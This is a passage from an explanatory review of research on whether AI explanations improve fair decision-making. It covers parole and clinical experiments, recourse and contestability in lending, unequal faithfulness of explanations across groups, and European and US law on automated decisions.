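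For a patient over 80, the heat maps could highlight areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To benefit from this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted areas were bone, realise that bone density reveals age, and conclude that the model might be using age as a shortcut. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The Hospitalist reports that most of the fall in accuracy came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

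Jabbour and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare groups of patients, but their result is directly relevant to fairness, because a clinician who follows a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80 will misdiagnose old people in particular. It is less clear how far the result applies to other kinds of explanation, since a plain statement that the patient's age had raised her score would have been much easier to act on than a heat map.

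Explanations may also add little when the advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of medical research, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent when they saw a model's predictions. It reached 88.5 percent when they also saw which areas of the scan had influenced the model, but that further gain was not statistically significant.

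### A reported improvement in parole decisions

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) most directly claims that explanations make decisions fairer. People in the study saw a chart of the model's overall racial bias instead of explanations of individual recommendations. The chart showed the size and direction of the bias and how much each input contributed to it.

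The 48 participants lived in the United States and had no special expertise. There were twelve each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates, whose profiles the researchers had based on the COMPAS data and paired with photographs. The researchers gave the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates and to men and women, so neither race nor sex helped predict who would reoffend. A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who reoffended or granted it to someone who did not.

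Every participant made decisions under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a bias chart. Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's results for men and women, and for Black and white candidates. They ignored the direction of the gap so that participants who favoured men would not cancel out those who favoured women. The average gap in accuracy between decisions about men and women was 24 points without AI, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with the charts. For decisions about Black and white candidates, it was 27, 17 and 11 points. After a correction for multiple tests, seven of the ten gaps examined differed significantly between conditions, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

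One reason to doubt this is that the researchers generated the charts with random numbers. No model produced the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time for every group, and "high bias" and "low bias" charts appeared equally often beside each kind of recommendation. This gave the researchers close control over what participants saw, but it also meant that the charts could not help anyone decide which recommendations to reject. Daish and colleagues acknowledge that the charts had no practical use for participants and that it is unclear why people became fairer.

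Another reason is that participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations, and 32 with charts. A gap calculated from fewer decisions is larger on average, even for someone who has no bias. When deciding alone, a participant judged only four men and four women. If she was right about three of the men and two of the women, her gap was 25 points.

It is possible to estimate how large the gaps would be by chance. The calculation that follows does not come from Daish and colleagues or from any other source. Suppose that every participant has the same probability *p* of being right about any candidate, whatever the candidate's sex or race, and judges *n* candidates from each group. The difference between her two accuracy rates then has an average of zero and a variance of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring direction, is

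average gap ≈ 2 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(π*n*)).

Participants were right about 60 percent of the time in all three conditions. With *p* = 0.6, the formula gives gaps of about 28, 20 and 14 points. An exact calculation, which does not need the bell curve, gives slightly lower figures:

| | Alone | With recommendations | With recommendations and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
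| Candidates from each group | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Average accuracy gap expected by chance | 26.7 points | 19.2 points | 13.7 points |
| Reported gap, men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Reported gap, Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |

People with no bias would therefore have produced almost the same fall. The reported gaps are slightly smaller than the expected ones, probably because the calculation treats all candidates as equally difficult to judge. Chance would produce somewhat smaller gaps if some candidates were easier than others, or if participants relied on recommendations that were right equally often for both groups.

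The number of decisions could also explain other results in the study. If participants denied parole half the time, chance alone would produce average gaps of 27, 20 and 14 percentage points between the groups' denial rates. The reported gaps between Black and white candidates were 27, 19 and 14. The gaps between men and women also fell, although the charts showed only racial bias and nobody had told participants that the AI might be biased by sex. The number of decisions would explain this fall more easily than the charts would.

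Daish and colleagues report that they checked the effect of the unequal numbers before the study with a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many artificial results at random. They found that the variability introduced by the design was not significant. They do not give the simulation's figures, so it is unclear whether it measured the average size of the gaps. Its conclusion is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, in which going from 8 decisions to 32 roughly halves the average gap.

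They also found that people who saw charts were better at choosing whom to deny. On average, 45 percent of the candidates a participant denied parole when working alone went on to reoffend, compared with 53 percent with recommendations and 63 percent with charts. The 45 percent figure is odd because half of all the candidates reoffended and participants were right 60 percent of the time, so more than 50 percent of all the denied candidates must have reoffended. The average was probably low because some participants denied very few people, which can make their individual percentages extreme. This too becomes less of a problem as the number of decisions grows.

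The charts may still have had an effect. Daish and colleagues could look for one in their existing data by comparing equal numbers of decisions from each condition, matched by group and outcome. The charts had a clearer effect on usability, which participants scored at 65 out of 100 with the charts and 76 when they worked alone. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent.

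### When explanations produce unwarranted trust

An explanation produces unwarranted trust when it makes people more willing to accept a decision without giving them better reasons to accept it. Even an accurate explanation can mislead people in this way. The job-related words in the occupation experiment faithfully described a real model and still produced unwarranted trust.

Schoeffer and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and others in which people given "placebic" explanations, which convey nothing about how a system works, trusted the system about as much as people given real ones. Schöffer's thesis, *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), which also covers the occupation experiment, reports that people rate a system as fairer the more information they get about it. Schöffer warns that the designers of a bad system could exploit this.

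*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a wider review of experiments, also found that explanations can make people more confident in their decisions and lead them to see the AI as more useful. But explanations often failed to help people rely on the AI appropriately, and in many studies they made that reliance less appropriate. In some experiments, people given explanations made better decisions than either people or the AI alone.

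The review's title suggests that the difference depends partly on whether an explanation lets people verify the answer. If a model highlights a line in a patient's notes that records a fracture, a doctor can read the line and see whether the model is right, but she has nothing to check if it reports that age added 12 points to a risk score. Fairness is even harder to verify from a single case.

People who are subject to a decision may be especially easy to reassure. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, describes an experiment by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants read an explanation of how the AI worked, others read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got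 no explanation.

Participants who received no explanation rated their intention to appeal at 5.26 on a scale of one to seven, compared with 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Their confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to participants feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

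That feeling may be justified, since a court that gives reasons does treat people better than one that gives none. Fewer pointless appeals would also save everyone time and money. But the explanation made people less inclined to appeal even though they had no evidence that the ruling was right. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and 20 of the rulings are wrong. If an explanation halves the number of appeals against both right and wrong rulings, half of the mistakes that appeals would have exposed will go uncorrected. A helpful explanation would discourage the 80 people who were rightly ruled against from appealing and encourage the other 20 to appeal. The reported results cannot show which would happen, and people may act differently after a real ruling than they say they would after an imaginary one.

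Greater trust can still help if people start out too suspicious of a good model. In the hospital experiment, clinicians who saw heat maps with the ordinary model gained slightly more accuracy than those who used it without them. But people in these experiments could rarely tell from the explanation whether the model deserved their trust. A company with an unfair model could therefore benefit as much from adding explanations as a company with a fair one.

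### What a sound test would measure

A sound test would record people's decisions as well as their opinions, in cases where the researchers know the right answer. Some of the model's advice should be wrong, so that the researchers can count helpful and harmful overrides separately. The wrong advice should also favour different groups in different cases. If every mistake follows the same stereotype, as in the occupation experiment, people can narrow the gap by distrusting the model, and the researchers can't distinguish that from good judgment.

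Each condition needs the same number of decisions, and enough of them to detect a change. Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time, and researchers want to find out whether an explanation shrinks the accuracy gap between two groups by five percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change, they would need about 3,000 decisions per group in each condition, by a standard calculation that treats all decisions as independent. In the parole study, participants working alone made 192 decisions about each group.

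Comparing decisions made with and without an explanation cannot show whether the explanation's content made the difference. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers addressed this by giving doctors some faulty explanations, made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions, without telling them. If people decide equally well with real and faulty explanations, they are not using their content. Studies can also compare an explanation with a plain warning that the model is biased. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), some people overrode a biased model once they had learned of its bias, even without an explanation.

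Finally, researchers should recruit people who do the job, test them under normal time pressure, and compare their decisions with what the institution could achieve by correcting the model itself. To produce an accurate version of the parole study's bias chart, the institution would have to measure the model's error rates for each group. It could then adjust the cut-offs directly, as Rodolfa and colleagues did, without relying on every caseworker to read the chart correctly and adjust for the bias by the right amount.

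## What can a rejected person do with an explanation, and do all groups get the same?

People affected by a decision usually see an explanation only after the decision has gone against them. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan and tells her that she would have got it with £6,000 more income. If she accepts that she was a poor risk, she can try to earn more and apply again, which is called recourse. If she believes she would have repaid the loan, she will want the refusal reversed, which requires contestability.

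Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat recourse and challenges to a decision as counterparts. Good recourse changes both the decision and the facts behind it, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it, whereas a successful challenge changes only the decision because the facts were already in her favour.

### Equal approval rates, unequal distances

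Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 60 points. It approves 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 50 of 100 from group B, so it satisfies demographic parity. But the rejected applicants fall short by different amounts:

| Points short of approval | Rejected applicants, group A | Rejected applicants, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average shortfall** | **6 points** | **15 points** |

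If each £1,000 of income adds a point, the average rejected applicant needs £6,000 more to reach the cut-off in group A and £15,000 more in group B. The groups could still have equal error rates, because error rates don't depend on how far rejected applicants are from the cut-off.

*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual measure of this problem as the difference between the groups' average distances, which is nine points here. An auditor can also count how many people could reach approval. If nobody can raise their income by more than £10,000, all 50 rejected members of group A have recourse, but only 20 of the 50 in group B do.

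Popoola and Sheppard report that Ustun, Spangher and Liu found such gaps in credit models, where members of some groups had to change more inputs, and by larger amounts. They also describe a training method by Gupta and colleagues that made the average effort needed to reverse a rejection more equal across groups, with little loss of accuracy.

However, a smaller gap in averages isn't always an improvement. Suppose the lender starts refusing 40 more members of group B, each now one point short. The group's average distance falls from 15 points to about nine, and the gap between the groups shrinks to less than three points, but nobody is better off and 40 people have lost their loans.

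These measures also assume that a person can change one input while the others stay the same. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) cite Karimi and colleagues' objection that a counterfactual describes what would have to be different but not how to bring it about, and that it ignores effects between inputs, such as income's effect on savings.

To see why this matters for fairness, suppose the lender also gives a point for each £1,000 of savings. Two applicants, one from each group, are both 12 points short, so the usual measure finds no gap. By the time they reapply, the applicant from group A will have saved half of any extra income, while the applicant from group B, who pays higher rent, will have saved only a fifth. Each extra £1,000 of income therefore adds 1.5 points to the first applicant's score and 1.2 points to the second's. The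 first needs a raise of £8,000, and the second needs £10,000.

In 2022, von Kügelgen and colleagues used causal models to study differences in recourse between groups. According to Popoola and Sheppard, the study showed that a model can be counterfactually fair and still make recourse harder for one group. This approach comes closer to measuring what people have to do to change a decision. Like counterfactual fairness, though, it depends on the causal model, so auditors who disagree about how much people save will find different gaps between groups.

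Recourse can also become invalid if the lender retrains its model. An applicant who is still working towards the income the lender asked for may then need an even higher one.

### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Huang and Grote point out that recourse leaves it to the applicant to change, which is misleading if the lender made the mistake. To define a mistake, Freiesleben and colleagues compare the decision with two standards. Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let *p*(*x*) be the true share of people with her record *x* who repay, and τ the lender's cut-off.

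- A refusal is wrong about the person if *y* = 1. The paper calls this "normatively contestable".
- A refusal is wrong on the record if *p*(*x*) > τ. The paper calls this "epistemically contestable".

The lender knows neither whether the applicant would repay (*y*) nor the probability that someone with her record would repay (*p*(*x*)). It has only a model's estimate, based on a record that may contain errors. Suppose the cut-off is 50 percent and 30 percent of people with her record repay. If she is one of them, the lender has turned down someone who would have repaid, even though refusing her was correct given her record.

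Both standards hold the lender to its own aims and chosen level of risk. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer this because people settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender can hardly reject its own principles. But an applicant cannot use these standards to argue that the cut-off is too strict. If discrimination has made a group less likely to repay, a refusal that reflects this can also be correct given the information on record. The paper acknowledges such ethical objections but does not pursue them.

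### What a strange explanation proves

Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions by revealing something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues found an example in the German Credit data, a set of 1,000 borrower records. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It makes no sense that a larger loan should be easier to get, or that such a small difference should matter.

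If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's answers must be wrong, but the wrong one could be the approval. Suppose the model approves only applicants whose true chance of repayment is between 25 and 75 percent. It refuses someone with a chance of 20 percent and approves someone with a chance of 26 percent. If the correct cut-off is 50 percent, the refusal is right, and the error that the counterfactual exposes is in the approval.

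The German applicant was also an extreme case, because the researchers searched all the refusals for the one with the closest counterfactual. The model was a decision tree that they had let grow without limit. It was right in 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right in about 70 percent. The strange explanation was therefore a good reason to distrust the model, but it did not prove that this applicant deserved a loan.

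LIME has a similar limitation. Suppose that over some range of incomes, the share of people who repay rises with income from 20 to 30 percent, while the model's estimate falls from 40 to 30 percent. LIME could correctly report that the model counts higher income against applicants, which is an absurd way to judge them. But if the cut-off is 50 percent, the model is still right to refuse everyone in that range, because both the actual share and the estimate are below it. The explanation shows that the model's estimates are wrong, but not that any decision is.

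The paper's third method, Anchors, finds a short rule that nearly always settles the model's decision for similar records. In the German data, one such rule was that the model refused everyone who had certain types of current account and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. An applicant might object that people with good savings should get long loans. If she is right, the model must be wrong about some people like her, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that her own refusal could still be correct.

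This part of the argument is weaker. If the savings rule has no exceptions and the applicant has good savings, her refusal must be wrong. The counterexample avoids this conclusion only by using a person whom the rule does not cover. However, when the rule does cover the applicant, she can prove the mistake from the rule alone and doesn't need the explanation.

### Evidence that could reverse a decision

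Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a lender to reverse a decision. One is disagreement within the Rashomon set, among models that the same training process could equally well have produced. Suppose 60 of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 40 approve her. If approval is right on the record, 60 models are wrong, and if refusal is right, 40 are wrong. In general,

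share of models that are wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share approving, share refusing).

At least 40 percent of the models are therefore wrong about her, but this doesn't mean her own refusal had a 40 percent chance of being wrong. The figure also doesn't depend on which way the majority went. If 95 models would have approved her and the lender used one of the other five, the formula gives only 5 percent, although her complaint seems much stronger than it would after an even split. And if every model was trained on the same faulty records, they may all agree on the wrong decision.

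Disagreement between the models is a good reason to look at the case again, but less clearly a reason to reverse the decision. If the models' estimates all lie between 48 and 52 percent, the applicant is a borderline case, and approving everyone like her would amount to lowering the cut-off. If the estimates range from 20 to 80 percent, the lender knows very little about her and should find out more.

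A rejected person has a better case for reversal when the data is wrong. Suppose an applicant's record includes a debt she has already paid, and the model approves her once the debt is removed. The lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data used about them and run the model on a limited number of altered records, neither of which the Houston teachers could do.

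The remaining kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was missing from the model's input. For example, if a program flags a student's essay for cheating, she might have handwritten notes and earlier drafts that show she wrote it herself. The model's output may have been reasonable given its input, but the school now has more evidence to consider.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that using more facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are as good as the facts allow. This is guaranteed only when the cut-off is 50 percent. Suppose a cautious lender requires an 80 percent chance of repayment and has 200 applicants whose chance is 85 percent. It approves them all, and 30 default. New facts then divide them into 100 people with a 95 percent chance and 100 with a 75 percent chance. The lender now refuses the second group, 75 of whom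 would have repaid, and five of the people it approves default. The number of mistakes rises from 30 to 80.

The lender is still better off by its own standards, since a cut-off of 80 percent implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as turning away a good one. But more information can hurt applicants as a group. In a real dispute, applicants would also submit only the facts that help them, so the lender would have to check what they left out.

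### Do counterfactuals help people to challenge decisions?

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They define contestability as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they consider the information sufficient if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. The German applicant's counterfactual could meet this standard even though it would not justify reversing the decision, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

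Huang and Grote are still pessimistic about counterfactuals, because an applicant may never receive the one she needs. They discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skilled service jobs. Employers rejected him after he took personality tests, and the rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. To build his case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also needed to show that his illness had affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support this, but another applicant with the same explanation might not.

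A decision usually has several counterfactuals, so the employer can choose which to reveal. It could truthfully tell Behm that he would have got an interview with more work experience. That might help him plan, because recourse depends on things a person can change. But a counterfactual that helps with recourse will rarely help with a discrimination claim, which usually depends on things a person can't change, such as race, sex or age.

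It may also be necessary to test characteristics in combination, since a model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a Black man. With three such characteristics there are seven combinations to change, and with ten there are 1,023. Even if none of these changes affects the decision, the model may discriminate through proxies, as Begley and colleagues' retrained census model did.

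In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan named Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he would not be at high risk if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron causes tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so he can argue that this pattern does not apply to him.

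His diagnosis is what Freiesleben and colleagues would call a neglected fact. He can learn from the counterfactual which fact to bring up, though it is not in itself evidence of a mistake. The example also shows how much knowledge this requires, perhaps more than the authors intended. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness, so the prediction may be right for a different reason.

Counterfactuals are least useful for finding wrong data. If a bank has miscalculated a mortgage applicant's debt-to-income ratio, she will discover this only if her explanation happens to include the ratio. As Huang and Grote say, it would be much easier to show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

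They suggest letting people choose and test several counterfactuals themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the model. This would prevent the institution from selecting only harmless explanations. Queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Case workers would also cost money.

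Both papers therefore recommend letting people query the model themselves. Neither tested whether this leads to more justified reversals, and we have some reason to doubt that it does. In the Dublin experiment on court rulings, explanations made people less inclined to appeal. Popoola and Sheppard also cite research by Menon and colleagues, who found that people from marginalised groups are less likely to challenge algorithmic explanations. A right to contest could then mostly benefit people already confident in dealing with institutions.

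### Are explanations equally faithful for every group?

Even people who know how to use an explanation may get one that does not match the model. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations are equally faithful for different groups. They trained neural networks and logistic regressions on four datasets, then explained each model with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and an additive model. They defined faithfulness as how often the simple model behind an explanation gave the same prediction as the original.

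An average can hide large differences. Suppose an explanation matches the model for 94 percent of men and 82 percent of women, and two-thirds of the people are men. The average is 90 percent, so a woman who relies on it will trust her explanation too much. The researchers calculated how far the worst-served group falls below the average, which is 8 points here, and the gap between groups, which is 12. For race in the bar exam data, with five groups, they averaged the gaps between all pairs. These are their results for neural networks, in percentage points:

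| Outcome predicted | Groups compared | LIME, worst group below average | LIME, gap between groups | Tree, worst group below average | Tree, gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

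The gaps were large in two datasets and small in the other two, and they did not always hurt the group one might expect. When there are only two groups, one can calculate the worse-served group's share of the records from the ratio of the two LIME figures. In the income data that share was about two-thirds, which matches the share of men, so LIME was less faithful for men.

SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its values add up to the model's output by construction. This is little reassurance, since an explanation can match the output and still give the wrong reasons. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short.

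Unequal faithfulness can also mislead someone who uses explanations to judge whether a model is fair. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

gap between groups in the explanation − gap between groups in the model = average error for group A − average error for group B,

where the error is the explanation's prediction minus the model's. Suppose a model approves half of each group. If the explanation correctly predicts 50 percent approval for group A but only 40 percent for group B, it shows a ten-point gap that does not exist. Errors in the other direction could hide a real one. The formula uses average errors, though, so wrong predictions in opposite directions cancel out. A group could get very poor explanations without any effect on the apparent gap.

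Attempts to reduce the gaps had mixed results. The researchers retrained LIME's simple models to give more weight to the cases the models had got wrong. This reduced the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets, but only one improvement was statistically significant, and only at the 10 percent level. Training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group didn't help consistently, and in one case made the gap much larger.

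It is uncertain how much these gaps affect decisions. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law school admissions officer who uses a model and its explanations, and found that larger gaps in faithfulness led to larger gaps in accuracy between decisions about men and decisions about women. But the simulation assumed that faithful explanations improve decisions, based on figures from an experiment on a different task. In the experiments on real recruiters' tasks and with clinicians, explanations did little to help people tell right advice from wrong.

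In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, published the same year, Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about explanation quality using measures that focus on individual inputs. Jabbar Zare and colleagues cite a later study, from 2025, in which Dhaini and colleagues found gender differences in how well feature attribution methods work on language models.

Popoola and Sheppard propose a general definition of fair explanations: among people with the same relevant facts, the distribution of explanations should not depend on their protected group. In symbols,

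P(*E* | relevant facts, group A) = P(*E* | relevant facts, group B),

where *E* is the explanation. Somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant, and a lender could satisfy the definition by telling every rejected applicant only that her score was too low. Identical explanations may also be of unequal use. The two applicants who were 12 points short could get exactly the same explanation, although one needed a raise of £8,000 and the other needed £10,000.

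Popoola and Sheppard therefore add further requirements, including that recourse require about the same effort on average for each group and that people in every group be equally able to understand and act on their explanations. They say that no existing metric captures this last requirement. Their proposed audit ends with a study in which members of the affected groups try to identify the main reason for a decision and say how they would contest it. The study is more expensive than comparing attributions, but it is the only step that would show whether people can use their explanations.

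### Readable rules for some, a black box for others

In a hybrid model, some people get a decision from a readable rule and the rest get one from a black box. Jabbar Zare and colleagues show an example trained on the COMPAS data:

1. If the person has no prior offences and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior offences and is 24 to 30, predict reoffending.
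3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior offences and is at least 30, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

Designers use hybrid models to keep some of a black box's accuracy while making part of the model readable, but different groups may get their predictions from different parts. In one hybrid, a 35-year-old with two prior offences can read the reason for his prediction and check whether the record is right, while a 20-year-old always gets his prediction from the black box, a random forest, whatever his record.

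Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this using each group's coverage, the share of its members who get a decision from the readable rules:

coverage disparity = highest group coverage − lowest group coverage.

If the rules cover 700 of 1,000 people in one group and 250 of 500 in another, the coverage disparity is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. The measure doesn't depend on what the model predicts, so a model that approves both groups at the same rate can still have a large coverage disparity.

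The researchers used three datasets: 7,214 defendants from the COMPAS data, 48,842 people in the census income data, and 208,358 people in a newer US survey on employment. They compared groups by age, gender and race. They used each of four training methods to train about 10,000 models on resampled data, and kept the models with nearly the best accuracy for their level of coverage.

Coverage, the share of people who got a readable rule rather than the black box, differed substantially between groups in almost every setting. In several cases the gap approached 100 percentage points, so nearly everyone in one group got a readable rule and almost no one in another did. With one method, Black defendants in the COMPAS data generally had lower coverage than other defendants.

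The disparities were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people, partly because overall coverage limits how large a disparity can be. If two groups are the same size and the rules cover 10 percent of people overall, the disparity can't exceed 20 percentage points, but at 50 percent it can reach 100.

Whether a particular person got a readable decision could also depend on luck. The study measures this as

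arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |*f* − ½|,

where *f* is the share of the good models that cover her with a rule. If all of them do, or none do, the result is 0, and if half of them do, it is 1. Arbitrariness was also highest at intermediate levels of coverage.

To reduce the disparities, Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the methods to discard any set of rules with a coverage disparity above a chosen limit, usually five points. This greatly reduced the disparities on new data. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models needed few or no additional rules. Among the COMPAS models with the highest coverage, tightening the limit on gender disparity from 25 to 5 points also reduced one method's average gap in equal opportunity from about 25 to 18 points. Such improvements did not occur in every case. The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness for individuals.

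It is encouraging that equal coverage requires little sacrifice, but it is not necessarily a benefit, because a developer could achieve it by sending more members of the better-covered group to the black box. The researchers also did not test whether people understand a decision better when a rule makes it. If the rules are less accurate than the black box, a person may get a clearer explanation but be more likely to receive a wrong decision.

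Predictions on the COMPAS data may not need a hybrid. Wang and colleagues found that black boxes were not significantly more accurate than readable models at predicting reoffending. Where that is true, an institution can close the coverage gap by using a readable model for everyone.

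## What does the law require, and does it ask for both?

People often get an explanation of a decision only because a law entitles them to one. Most of these laws protect personal data or borrowers, and lawmakers wrote them separately from the laws against discrimination. A lender can therefore comply with either kind of law while breaking the other, for example by explaining every refusal properly but discriminating in whom it refuses.

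### Explanations in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 22 allows these decisions when a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

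The word "solely" left room for evasion. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to lenders, and after a bank refused a woman a loan, the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would have had to give an explanation, though only SCHUFA could. The Houston teachers had the same problem with their school district and SAS.

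The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settles what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a bad risk. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her little except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and said the rest was a trade secret.

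An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK needed much more:

- the personal data used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

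The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. It added that a system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it.

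The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. A company that explains a black box with LIME may therefore break the rule without knowing it. But the Court did not say how to test for faithfulness, and CK's case shows why a test matters. The information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good, although the phone company had rejected her as a bad risk. The Court said Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

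The ruling also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied customers access whenever disclosure would reveal a trade secret. This goes further than the Wisconsin court did for Eric Loomis, but CK may still never see the formula.

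The Court had no reason to ask whether the score was fair, because the questions from Vienna concerned only what the company had to tell CK. The expert gave CK's sex as one example of the data behind the score, but even a perfect explanation of her score would not show whether women tend to score lower than men with the same finances.

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions has the same limit. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from the French data protection regulator, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in August for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human involvement. The system suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber says it will appeal and that its policies include human reviews, according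 to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report.

The regulators did not have to show that Uber treated any group of drivers worse than another, which makes Article 22 easier to enforce. But if some passengers give lower ratings to drivers of a particular ethnic origin, a human who reviews each case and follows the ratings could satisfy Article 22 without correcting the bias.

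Two newer laws cover decisions in which a human takes part. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their point of view and request a human review. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

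A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether people can rely on it before those dates.

### Reasons for refusal in American lending

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not they use a computer to decide. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough.

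The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick the reasons when a lender uses a points score. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant, or furthest below the average of those who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose a refused applicant has these points:

| | Her points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants just above the cut-off |
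|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Years at one address | 5 | 12 | 15 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 15 points on income and 7 on address, so income is the main reason. Compared with those just above the cut-off, she falls short by 8 points on income and 10 on address, so address is the main reason. Both answers are acceptable under the commentary. These methods are an early form of feature attribution, and like Shapley values, they depend on whom the applicant is compared with. The lender would list both factors here, but if there were fifty, the choice of method could determine which ones she is told about, because the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help her.

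The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she had moved too recently. CK's right in Europe is stronger in this respect, but the American duty is broader because it applies equally to a loan officer who refuses someone without using a model.

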